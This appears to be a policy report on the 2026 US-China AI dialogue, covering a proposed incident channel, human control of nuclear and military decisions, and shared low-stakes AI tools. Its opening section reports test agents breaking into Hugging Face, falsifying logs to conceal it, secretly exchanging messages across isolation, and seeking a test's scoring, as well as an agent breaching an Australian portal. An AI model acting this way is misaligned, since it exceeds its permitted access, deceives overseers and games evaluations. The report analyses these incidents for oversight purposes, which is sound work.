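The governments had practical reasons to want a warning line. An AI agent is a system that carries out many-step tasks by itself, for example by running programs and visiting websites. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers publish AI models, and tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had been trading messages and files on an unauthorised board. The agents seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test would be scored.

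Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. As an American ally, Australia could ask Washington for an explanation through ordinary channels. If the portal had been Chinese, security officials in Beijing would have traced an intruder in the country's health records to an American company, and few of them would have guessed that it was a test gone wrong.

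A third case concerned an AI-generated report rather than a break-in. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, retells a CNN report of 18 September. In the spring, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to analyse a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he was not aware of the matter.

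Huxiu hints at a link between the story and the New York talks, which opened two days after it appeared. Neither government has connected the two. The presidents had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue, so the ship cannot be the reason for it, but the story may have made a warning line easier to justify on both sides.

The number of incidents is itself a problem. Huxiu cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of 1,664 cases of AI systems escaping control by August, including 306 in July alone, or about ten a day. Most were presumably minor, and people would soon stop reading a channel that reported them all.

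### The parts of the channel

Even with an agreement to set up an incident channel, somebody has to notice an incident, decide that it qualifies, tell their government and write the message, and somebody on the other side has to receive it, check it and act on it. Public statements up to early December 2026 cover little of this.

| Part of the channel | Status |
|---|---|
| A line between the two governments | Agreed, with no opening date |
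| What triggers a warning | Agreed only as "incidents"; experts have proposed thresholds |
| Who reports an incident to the government | Proposed: compulsory reporting by large AI companies |
| Who sends and answers warnings | Proposed: technical staff in safety institutes or new regulators |
| What a warning contains | Unknown |
| How the other side checks it | Unknown |
| What happens after a warning | Unknown |

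According to EconoTimes, Bessent said either side should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. He has not said what makes an incident serious, and VOA asked several specialists what might qualify. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought one likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

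The three proposals would cover different known cases. Triolo's trigger would cover the July attack because Hugging Face is an American company, but Chan's probably would not, because nobody seems to have reported harm on that scale. The Australian portal falls outside Triolo's rule because it is in neither country. None of the three clearly covers the cargo ship case, in which a person believed a chatbot's answer, even though American troops nearly boarded a Chinese vessel.

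The governments may also disagree about who decides that something is a serious threat to national security. According to Huxiu, this point is unsettled, and Beijing wants reciprocity so that Washington does not define the term alone. This is a Chinese commentator's account, and no official text confirms it. The worry about who decides is still reasonable, because if each government judged its own incidents, it could keep quiet about an embarrassing one and say it fell below the threshold.

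Neither government can warn the other about an incident it has not heard of. Triolo said that both would first need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law, so a warning would depend on a company's goodwill or on state rules. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, and much less time if lives are in immediate danger. A regulator can still learn from an accident reported after 15 days, but a foreign government facing an unexplained intrusion would need to know sooner.

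The idea has support in China. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gong Ke, who heads an institute on China's AI development strategy, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports (DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*). He was arguing against American calls to slow AI down and was not discussing the bilateral line.

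Aviation offers a model for some of the blanks in the table, such as who must notify whom and who may examine the evidence. Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes must promptly notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it, and each of them may send a representative to the investigation. These rules work partly because a crash is hard to conceal and investigators from several countries can examine the wreckage. But the evidence of an AI incident is in a company's private records, and the country that most wants to see it may be the company's strongest competitor.

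Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but they cannot be on call for incidents. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Chinese engineers might hesitate to tell it much because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls. According to Huxiu, China had not yet clearly taken on its side of the channel. Sisson wanted a faster route for the worst cases, so that news of an incident involving nuclear command systems or something equally vital would quickly reach both countries' leaders. This would require a desk for engineers and a separate route to the top. After the 2001 collision, the American ambassador could not reach anyone at the foreign ministry, which suggests that the two governments should test both routes in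 advance.

### One case as a warning message

The Hugging Face attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to the technical report it published in August. Suppose that the channel had existed, and that OpenAI had told the American government at once. A first message to Beijing that day might have read:

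> Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, an American company. OpenAI was testing the agents and did not intend them to leave the test. It believes it has contained them. We do not yet know whether they changed any models that Chinese companies publish on Hugging Face, or whether they entered computers in China. We attach the internet addresses they used. Please search your records for these addresses and tell us what you find. We will report again within 24 hours, even if we have learned nothing new.

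Beijing would have had good reason to read the message, because Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish their models on Hugging Face. Beijing would have learned least from the sentence about intentions, since a government that had ordered the attack would write the same thing.

The list of addresses is worth more, because Chinese engineers could check it against their own records that afternoon without having to trust anyone in Washington. It is also a costly signal in the sense of Kydd's theory, since a government that was using the same machines for spying would not want to help its target look for them. The signal is imperfect because the sender chooses what goes on the list.

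The agents had falsified logs, so an honest American official could easily have sent Beijing false information. Beijing might then have taken a later correction for a change of story. The message's admission of what Washington does not know is therefore among its most useful parts, as is its promise of another report at a fixed time. Corrections would do less damage if officials agreed in advance that early reports are often wrong.

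Timing is harder to fix. The message would have arrived nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A better line would not have shortened that delay, because the company did not know. Washington could have sent a message on 16 July saying only that an unknown party had broken into a platform both countries use, but a government gains little from telling its rival about an attack by someone it cannot identify.

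A skilled reader could also learn something from the message's addresses and description about how OpenAI runs its tests and where they are weak. Triolo thought an incident channel could stay useful in periods of high tension but would last only if both sides protected the sensitive information passed through it. If the Chinese office that received the addresses passed them to hackers, OpenAI would presumably fight the next request from its own government.

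The governments have also not said what Beijing would have had to send in return. It might have sent its search results, a bare acknowledgement, or nothing. A channel on which only one side reports would not last long.

The best-known incidents of 2026 involved American models, so in its first year the channel could carry several warnings from Washington and none from Beijing. American officials would then have to judge whether Chinese agents behave better, Chinese companies notice fewer incidents, or someone had decided not to send a warning. To tell which, they would need independent information about Chinese incidents, which the channel does not provide.

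### Chips, tariffs and the Nvidia affair

The two governments kept chip controls off the agenda in September, and both had set disputes aside before. On 8 September three US agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Huxiu points out that China responded to the accusation but still came to New York twelve days later.

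On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Commerce published the rule, but according to Mint the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue for the United States, had therefore helped write the rule that most angered China. It had also imposed sanctions on a Chinese AI start-up over an alleged theft of trade secrets. On 1 December, Xinhua reported, China's commerce ministry included the chip rule and these sanctions in a list of American measures that it said departed from what the presidents had agreed.

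Bessent's double role may help, since He Lifeng can take a complaint about chips to someone with the power to change the rule. It also makes it difficult to keep chips out of the AI talks. The Chinese delegation raised a formal objection about chips at Geneva. The 2026 agenda leaves them out, but Bessent and He deal with both subjects, and Beijing now describes the chip rule as a breach of the same understandings on which the AI dialogue rests.

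The Nvidia affair made matters worse in Washington. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, resigned in November after revelations about his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, whom the US government is investigating over possible chip smuggling. Bessent said in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) that the subject did not come up with Xi, and Trump said he had not raised it. Nvidia had reinstated Huang by 25 November, according to an Africanews headline.

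The affair's effect on the channel is probably indirect. It set cabinet members against each other. Bessent publicly faulted the Commerce Department for not blacklisting a company connected with the suspected agent, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, came under scrutiny for his part in keeping advanced chips out of China. After that, an American official who proposed sending details of an OpenAI accident to an office in Beijing would have to expect questions from Congress. This is a guess about incentives, since nobody seems to have said publicly that the affair changed the AI talks.

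In late November the US trade representative proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, including China, after an investigation into excess industrial capacity. On 26 November, the day before the reported date of the AI round, China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington change course and reserved the right to respond, according to etnet's *【關稅戰】美擬對華加徵301關稅，中國商務部促糾正錯誤做法* (2026). The trade truce of October 2025 expires in January.

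Even so, Beijing has maintained contact, which it often suspended in the past. Officers from both militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications. Their working group on maritime safety met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, starting two days after the chip rule appeared, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The farm talks followed a few days later. A memorandum on preventing military accidents is moving slowly, partly because American officials disagree about it. Since the two governments were still meeting, a break in contact does not explain any delay to the AI round.

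### How far contact can go

Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has a reason to hold back anything that might help the other. He still thinks the talks could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

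Chan and Kelly and colleagues are more hopeful about contact than McGuire, who rules out little of what they ask for. Kelly and colleagues want officials to be in the habit of talking before the first emergency. Chan had proposed a hotline that needed no broad trust and now expects a narrow one for incidents with serious consequences. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls a conversation about risks the "low-hanging fruit" and wants each country to reduce those risks within its own system. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation.

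So they disagree mostly about what comes after the small steps. McGuire's argument explains why the governments have agreed on a line but published nothing about how it would work, since each missing part, from the threshold to the checking, would require one side to reveal something to the other. It explains Shenzhen less well, because the two presidents apparently went further there than in September, on a military subject and during a dispute over chips. But they put nothing in writing, and a government gives up little by agreeing to an unwritten understanding.

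The two governments also need more regular contact. As far as is publicly known, the AI dialogue has met once in 2026, as part of a day of trade talks. The military working groups met more than once in November alone. Officials could start with a monthly test message, which the other side must acknowledge within an hour, and a yearly exercise in which both desks work through an invented accident. Neither would reveal anything about a model, and together they would show whether someone is staffing the other end of the channel.

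Practice would not guarantee an answer in a crisis. In February 2023 the telephone line between the two defence ministries was nearly fifteen years old, and the Chinese side still refused a call about the balloon. But the receiver has a much better reason to answer an AI warning. Beijing lost little by refusing Lloyd Austin's call, whereas a government that ignored a message about an intruder in its hospital networks would mainly hurt itself. The incident channel is more likely to fail on the sender's side, because a company has not noticed what its agents did or an official would rather not tell a rival about it.

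## The leaders' statements on human control of nuclear and military decisions

The presidents have also made statements about decisions AI should never make alone. Biden and Xi made one about nuclear weapons in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, and both governments published it. Trump and Xi discussed military decisions more generally in Shenzhen two years later, but the only detailed account of their agreement comes from a television interview with Scott Bessent.

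### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The English-language account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same words, except that the leaders "stressed" the need. Neither verb commits anyone to do anything. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the American readout would call this an agreement (The White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024), but the published sentence is weaker than that.

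The two accounts differ more in the sentences around it. The White House added that the leaders wanted to address the risks of AI and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's main readout, which consists mostly of Xi's own remarks, mentions neither point. Three and a half hours later, the spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both. Comparing only the two main readouts would therefore wrongly suggest that the two sides disagreed.

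The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, though both governments placed it among their sentences on AI. Read literally, it rules out any machine, however simple, that could launch a nuclear weapon by itself. It covers only the decision to use the weapons.

Suppose satellites detect what may be missiles rising from the Pacific. One AI system sorts the data and reports an attack with 97% confidence. A second predicts where the missiles will land, and a third ranks the possible responses. A president with a few minutes to act chooses the response at the top of the list. The government has still kept to the Lima statement because a human made the decision, even though all of the president's information came from machines.

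The statement therefore does not cover warning, advice on targets, or the networks that carry orders to submarines and missile crews. It also leaves out planning, since AI could help write the war plans years before a president has to choose among them. Nor does it specify which human must be in control, so a president could hand the decision to a junior officer without contradicting it.

Neither government can check whether the other complies. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not the software in a command bunker, which engineers could replace overnight. Foreign inspectors who examined that software would learn how to attack it.

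### How the two governments reached it

The American position predated the Lima meeting. The 2022 US review of nuclear policy promised human control, and a White House official quoted in GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* (2024) said that Washington had long made clear that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon".

China was slower to agree. The White House had disclosed that Beijing refused to commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans, according to GZERO Media. In September 2024, 60 of about 100 countries at a summit in Seoul on military AI adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action" that included human control of nuclear weapons, but China did not. The Seoul text was broader than the Lima sentence, calling for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China may have objected to that breadth,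 or to other parts of the document, which covered military AI in general. But the refusal that the White House described concerned the nuclear decision itself, so Beijing seems to have changed its position on that narrow point within about a year.

When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan how the agreement had come about, he said he could not speak for China's decision-making, and added only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside in 2023 and now there was one. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks, and participants in the Track II meetings credit their own work. Beijing may also have wanted to leave something cooperative on the record before Trump took office, though this is a guess based on the timing. Trump had just won the American election, and the Chinese overview of the Lima meeting emphasised stability during the change of government.

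Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggested this promise as a starting point for the two countries early in 2024, before either government adopted it. In Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like*, he called it "not a huge sacrifice" but "meaningful symbolism".

### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further than the one sentence the two leaders had agreed on in Lima. Its resolution 80/23 demanded "human control and oversight" of the systems that command nuclear weapons and carry orders to them, including systems that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons voted for it. The United States,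 Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did three countries without nuclear weapons. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

These votes do not show that Washington or Beijing wants machines to launch missiles, because nuclear-armed governments have reason to reject the resolution whatever it demands about AI. It opens by reaffirming that the only absolute guarantee against the use of nuclear weapons is to eliminate them (UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025)). But the resolution also covered warning systems and command networks, which the Lima sentence leaves out, and neither government took this chance to support human control of them. The Assembly asked only that people control and oversee AI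 in these systems, not that governments ban it, so the two governments turned down a fairly modest demand.

UN votes on military AI in general show a change in American policy. In 2024 a UN committee backed a resolution on the subject by 165 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea opposed (United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). The United States neither opposed it nor abstained. A year later the General Assembly passed a follow-up that asked for little more than informal discussions in Geneva, and the United States voted against it, together with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. China neither opposed nor abstained in either year.

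By the end of 2025 the United States was opposing UN texts on military AI, whereas in 2024 China had been the one refusing to sign. The United States seems to have voted this way more because of the UN's role than because of its views on weapons. In February 2026 it and Paraguay cast the only votes against a UN scientific panel on AI, which China supported. AP (2026) reported that an American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, said AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". The United States might still accept wording in a bilateral statement with China that it would reject at the UN.

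### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", The Straits Times reported.

The first rule applies to every military decision, while the second applies only to major actions. If a drone picked out and destroyed a single truck on its own, it would break the first rule but probably not the second. It is also unclear how much a person would have to do. Centrum.cz raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or someone would have to confirm each strike. If approving the operation were enough, a general could approve an air campaign and leave AI to choose a thousand targets over the next few days.

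The rule would not have prevented the near-boarding of the Chinese cargo ship either. If American troops had boarded the ship, officers would have ordered it based on a false report from a chatbot, and they would still have complied with everything Bessent described.

No official American text of this understanding seems to exist. A White House fact sheet from September, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), mentioned the AI dialogue and the incident channel. Shortly after the November meeting, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Americans had not yet published their account, and no text on the military point seems to have followed by early December. The closest thing is a post relaying Bessent's words by Rapid Response 47, a White House account on X. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026)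 reported that the White House had not answered The Epoch Times' request for more information when the story was published.

Trump's remarks were vaguer. On the day of Bessent's interview, he told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", which sounds like a plan rather than an agreement. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody explained what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them.

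China's account of the Shenzhen meeting contains no limit on military use of AI. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) also attributes the line to Xi. After the Lima meeting, the ministry had written that "the two Presidents" stressed the need for human control, whereas in Shenzhen Xi urged it on Trump.

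In 2024 China's first readout also left out military AI, but a fuller version appeared the same day. This time no fuller version seems to have followed. Perhaps Bessent presented a general exchange as a rule, or perhaps Xi agreed in person but did not want a published limit on his armed forces. Beijing does not seem to have contradicted Bessent, but a government that wants the talks to continue would stay silent in either case.

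| Text | What people must control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | "All actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons | Signed | Did not sign |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmed | Affirmed |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command and communication systems | Voted against | Abstained |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Major military actions (Bessent); AI in general (China) | Described by Bessent; no official text known | No military limit in its account |

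It is also unclear how far Bessent's words bind the American military, since he runs the Treasury. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who now uses the title Secretary of War, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The command could keep people involved in every major action and still give machines many smaller decisions. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability in the armed forces, as Frudd noted. Congress has not passed them. If it did, American officers would have a rule that did not depend on accounts of what was said in Shenzhen.

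### The case for such statements

Sullivan defended the Lima statement by saying that officials had to "start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there". He did not think either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, but he worried that two powers with nuclear weapons and advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. On that view, the statement was useful even though neither side had to change its plans, because it gave officials an agreed starting point.

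The two presidents' statement might also matter later. AI warning systems will get faster, and a general may eventually argue that waiting for a president takes too long. A leader who wants to refuse, or a worried officer, could then cite the statement. Nobody can say how much weight that argument would carry in a secret debate, but it would carry more than if the presidents had never taken a position.

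The principle seems to be spreading among nuclear powers. In October 2026 an Indian delegate told the UN that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). That is very close to the Lima sentence, and India had abstained on the broader resolution ten months earlier. India may have reached this view independently of Washington and Beijing. Still, a nuclear-armed state can evidently accept the narrow principle even when it will not endorse rules for its command systems.

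Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS has the most developed plan for building on the Lima statement. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) proposes that the two countries persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control and then promote it through the UN. They could also extend it to other weapons that play a large part in deterrence, after experts have discussed unofficially which ones to include. To make the principle more detailed, they would divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into individual steps, identify the risk at each one, and agree on red lines. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wants both sides to consider AI's possible benefits too. It might, for example, recognise a false alarm sooner than a tired officer would.

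Britain and France should be easy to persuade, since they joined the United States in a similar promise in 2022. Russia would be harder, and Shenzhen offered an obvious opportunity. On the day Trump met Xi, the two of them and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration repeating that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no date set, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, writes that it also covered UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials in international courts. Neither account mentions human control of nuclear weapons. Either nobody proposed it or somebody objected, and both would be discouraging for Sun's plan. Putin also told reporters that nobody would be forced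 to comply with the declaration.

### What a promise adds to a track record

The main objection to the Lima statement is that it required no sacrifice, so it was hardly a signal in Kydd's sense. A government that secretly planned to automate its nuclear launches could easily have agreed to it, since nobody could have detected the plan.

Suppose that an American official was already 90% sure that China had no such plan. If a Chinese government without the plan would certainly sign, and one with the plan would sign with a probability of 90%, then by Bayes' rule China's signature raises the official's confidence to about 91%. If a government with the plan would sign only half the time, confidence would rise to about 95%.

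China's earlier refusal complicates this argument, because Beijing had no obvious reason to hold out unless it saw some drawback to signing. Officials there may have disliked accepting an American formula, wanted to save the concession for a better moment, or wished to keep their options open. Signing is evidence of good faith only if it is harder for a government that plans to break the promise than for one that plans to keep it. The first two reasons would have applied equally to both. Only the third would have made a government that planned to cheat more reluctant, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered. China's change of mind is therefore better evidence that Beijing was willing to work with Washington than that it would keep the promise.

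In the two years since Lima, neither government is known to have broken the promise. But neither has had to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, so this is almost no evidence that the promise would hold.

Bessent's rule would be tested more often, because major military operations do happen, as when the United States fought Iran this year. But each side can rarely see who made a decision on the other side, or how carefully. China has a small advantage because American officials talk to journalists, which is how Beijing could learn about the cargo ship. The United States has no comparable way to learn about Chinese mistakes. If both governments kept to the rule equally well, the American record would probably look worse.

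Promises about procedures would be easier to test. Each government could publish the rule its officers must follow when an AI system reports an attack, including who has to confirm the report with a second source. It could then invite officers from the other country to watch an exercise with invented data. The visitors would learn little about the real sensors, but they would see whether the people supposed to question the system's report did so. The exercise would not prove what would happen in a war. Sun doubts that the two sides are ready even for this and advises them to build on principles before starting substantive military talks or technical cooperation.

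## Low-stakes tasks on which both countries could use one AI system

The United States and China could start by using a shared AI tool for routine work that both governments already do, such as translating each other's regulations, because promises about nuclear launches are hard to check and nearly impossible to practise. Whether a task is suitable depends on how much damage a wrong answer could do, whether each country can check the answer alone, what secrets the tool's use would expose, and what capabilities it would give the other country.

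### Four tests for a task

Damage includes the effects of both sabotage and honest error. It is usually small when staff have time to catch a mistake before anyone acts on it.

Each country also has to be able to check the system's answers on its own. If it has to ask the other country's experts, it is trusting those experts as well as the system.

Users can leak secrets through the questions they type, the data they enter and the faults they report. An analyst who looked up the weather at the same three harbours every morning would reveal something about the navy's plans to a rival monitoring the queries, even though the weather is public.

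One country transfers capability to the other when the tool, or skill in using it, lets the other do something it could not do before. If both governments use a model that anyone can download, they transfer almost none, although their staff may learn each other's techniques for getting better results from it.

The tests on secrets and capability draw on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which lists four risks of working with a rival on AI safety research. The work could advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in something both sides use. The paper is about research, which creates new knowledge. Using a finished model creates much less, so it carries almost no risk of advancing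 dangerous AI everywhere. Sabotage remains a danger, and its seriousness depends on how much damage a bad answer can do and whether the victim would notice.

Rivals have shared technology on similar terms before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides wanted to prevent accidents and that the early devices could be described without revealing anything about the weapons because they were so simple. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. The planes could carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, and the country being observed could inspect the plane first or supply its own plane. An agreed AI model that each side runs on its own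 computers follows the same idea. But the United States left the treaty in 2020, and Russia left a year later.

### Candidate tasks

The table applies the four tests to several kinds of work. The ratings are judgements and assume that each side runs a private copy of a published open-weight model.

| Task | Damage if the answer is wrong | Can each side check alone? | Secrets exposed | Capability transferred |
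|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating agreed texts and keeping a glossary | Small | Yes, against the original | Almost none if the texts are public | Almost none |
| Weather forecasts and disaster warnings | Small for a daily forecast, large for a missed typhoon | Yes, within days, but disasters are rare | Local measurements | Little |
| Crop surveillance | Moderate, because it can move prices | Partly, by satellite | Early news of a bad harvest | Little |
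| Disease surveillance | Large if it misses an outbreak | No, without the other side's patient records | Outbreaks and health data | Possibly serious, if the model handles genetic data |
| Agreed safety tests on one model | Small, unless someone releases a model because of the result | Yes, by repeating the tests | Depends on the subject | Some skill in drawing out a model's abilities |
| Analysing a joint incident exercise | None outside the exercise | Yes, because the organisers invented the incident | How each side investigates | Some skill in tracing intrusions |

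Translation is the most suitable of these tasks. Chinese laws usually express a duty with the word *yingdang*. If a program translates it as "should" instead of "must", an American official might believe that Chinese companies are free to ignore a rule that binds them. A bilingual reader with the original would catch the mistake in seconds. The same tool could help maintain a glossary by flagging official texts that use a listed term in a new way, extending work that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams now do by hand. As Kydd's theory predicts, the weakness of translation is that a hostile government would do it honestly too.

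Weather forecasts are unusually easy to check, because both countries can compare them with the next day's weather. A model can predict thousands of ordinary days correctly and still miss a rare storm, so the shared forecast could serve only as a second opinion while each country's weather service kept control of its own warnings. Secrecy becomes a problem if the partners try to improve the model with more local measurements, since readings from a coast near a naval base would interest a foreign navy.

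Joint crop surveillance would tempt each government to hold back its best data, because the data has commercial value. China buys American soybeans, and a Chinese buyer who learned early that the American harvest was poor would buy before the price rose. A tool that only identified plant diseases from photographs both sides had chosen would avoid most of this problem. Surveillance of human disease fails more of the tests. A government that reports an outbreak may face travel and trade restrictions, so it has a reason to hide one, and the other side lacks the hospital records to check.

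Safety testing is a good candidate for joint work only on some subjects. Testing whether a model can help someone break into a power station would reveal what the testers know about power stations, while testing how often it invents facts would not. Bucknall and colleagues point out that testing in several languages needs people who know each language and culture, so Chinese and American testers would each have knowledge the other needs. They would still have to avoid political disputes. Matt Sheehan told Axios that the United States would not help Beijing test its censorship systems, and having American and Chinese testers grade answers about the Tiananmen crackdown would raise the same problem.

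An exercise with an invented incident comes closest to the purpose of the incident channel. Both teams would receive the same made-up computer records and use the same model to work out what an escaped AI agent had done. The organisers would know the answer, so neither team would have to take the other's word for it. However, each team would see how the other investigates, and that knowledge can help someone hide evidence in a later incident.

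### What experts have proposed

Most proposals stop well short of a shared AI system. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026), writing for Brookings in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call for American and Chinese specialists to exchange testing protocols and ways of reducing risk. They borrow Sheehan's word "parallel" to describe an arrangement in which each government acts for its own reasons and neither makes its safety measures depend on the other's. They allow that red lines might come later, after gradual confidence-building has restored some trust. A shared tool would require the opposite arrangement, since each government would rely on something it had agreed with the other.

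In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS proposes a joint technical working group, emergency contact points between agencies, and AI watermarks that work across both countries' systems. Watermarks are hidden marks that let software identify the source of AI-generated text or images. If each country's software could read the other's marks, the two countries would depend on a common technical standard, though not on one AI model. Xiao thinks protecting children and helping workers adjust may be the least sensitive subjects.

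Camp and Bachman mostly propose more talks, but they also suggest that Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center could bring the two sides together as a neutral third party. The center has worked on confidence-building and monitoring since 1994, including with Russian scientists. Beijing might find it hard to see the center as neutral, because it is part of an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

Castro, one of a few supporters of joint testing, proposes "red-team exercises" in which researchers from both countries deliberately try to make advanced models misbehave. Academic or international bodies would run them under strict protection of intellectual property. He argues that a model that helps someone design a biological weapon endangers everybody, whereas an unsafe self-driving car is a domestic problem, and that both countries now pay separately for the same research. His claim that this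 would not require trust seems too optimistic. If a joint team found a way to make a model plan a cyberattack, researchers from both countries would go home knowing how to do it. Protecting the developer's intellectual property would not prevent this, but limiting the exercises to harmless faults might.

The closest thing to a proposal for joint use is *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026) by Xiao Junyong, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who is not connected with Xiao Qian's work. Xiao Junyong calls for joint approaches to red-teaming and safety assessment, and for cooperation on open-source software and "the deployment of proven applications". That last phrase could cover a shared tool, or it could mean that each country helps poorer ones install its own products.

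| Proposal | What the two sides would share | Kind of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Hass and Chan (Brookings) | Safety guidelines, examples of attempted misuse, a hotline | Information |
| MacCarthy and Schonander (Brookings) | Testing methods and ways to reduce risk | Information |
| Xiao (Tsinghua CISS) | Technical working group, contact points, compatible watermarks | Information and a technical standard |
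| Camp and Bachman (Sandia) | Meetings with more engineers, hosted by a laboratory | Information |
| Castro | Incident records and red-team exercises | Information and joint testing |
| Xiao Junyong | Safety assessment, open-source software, proven applications | Joint testing, possibly a tool |

Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices is an information-sharing proposal. Analysts quoted by Axios in early 2024 thought joint safety exercises could follow an early success in the talks. The Lima statement was arguably that success, but no public exercise followed. Specialists who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* in autumn 2026 did not expect the governments to discuss technological cooperation.

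### Which safety work is easiest to share

Bucknall and colleagues compared four kinds of technical work and judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and agreed protocols. They considered shared infrastructure and model testing harder but did not rule out either. They based this ranking on argument, because there has been little cooperation of this kind to measure.

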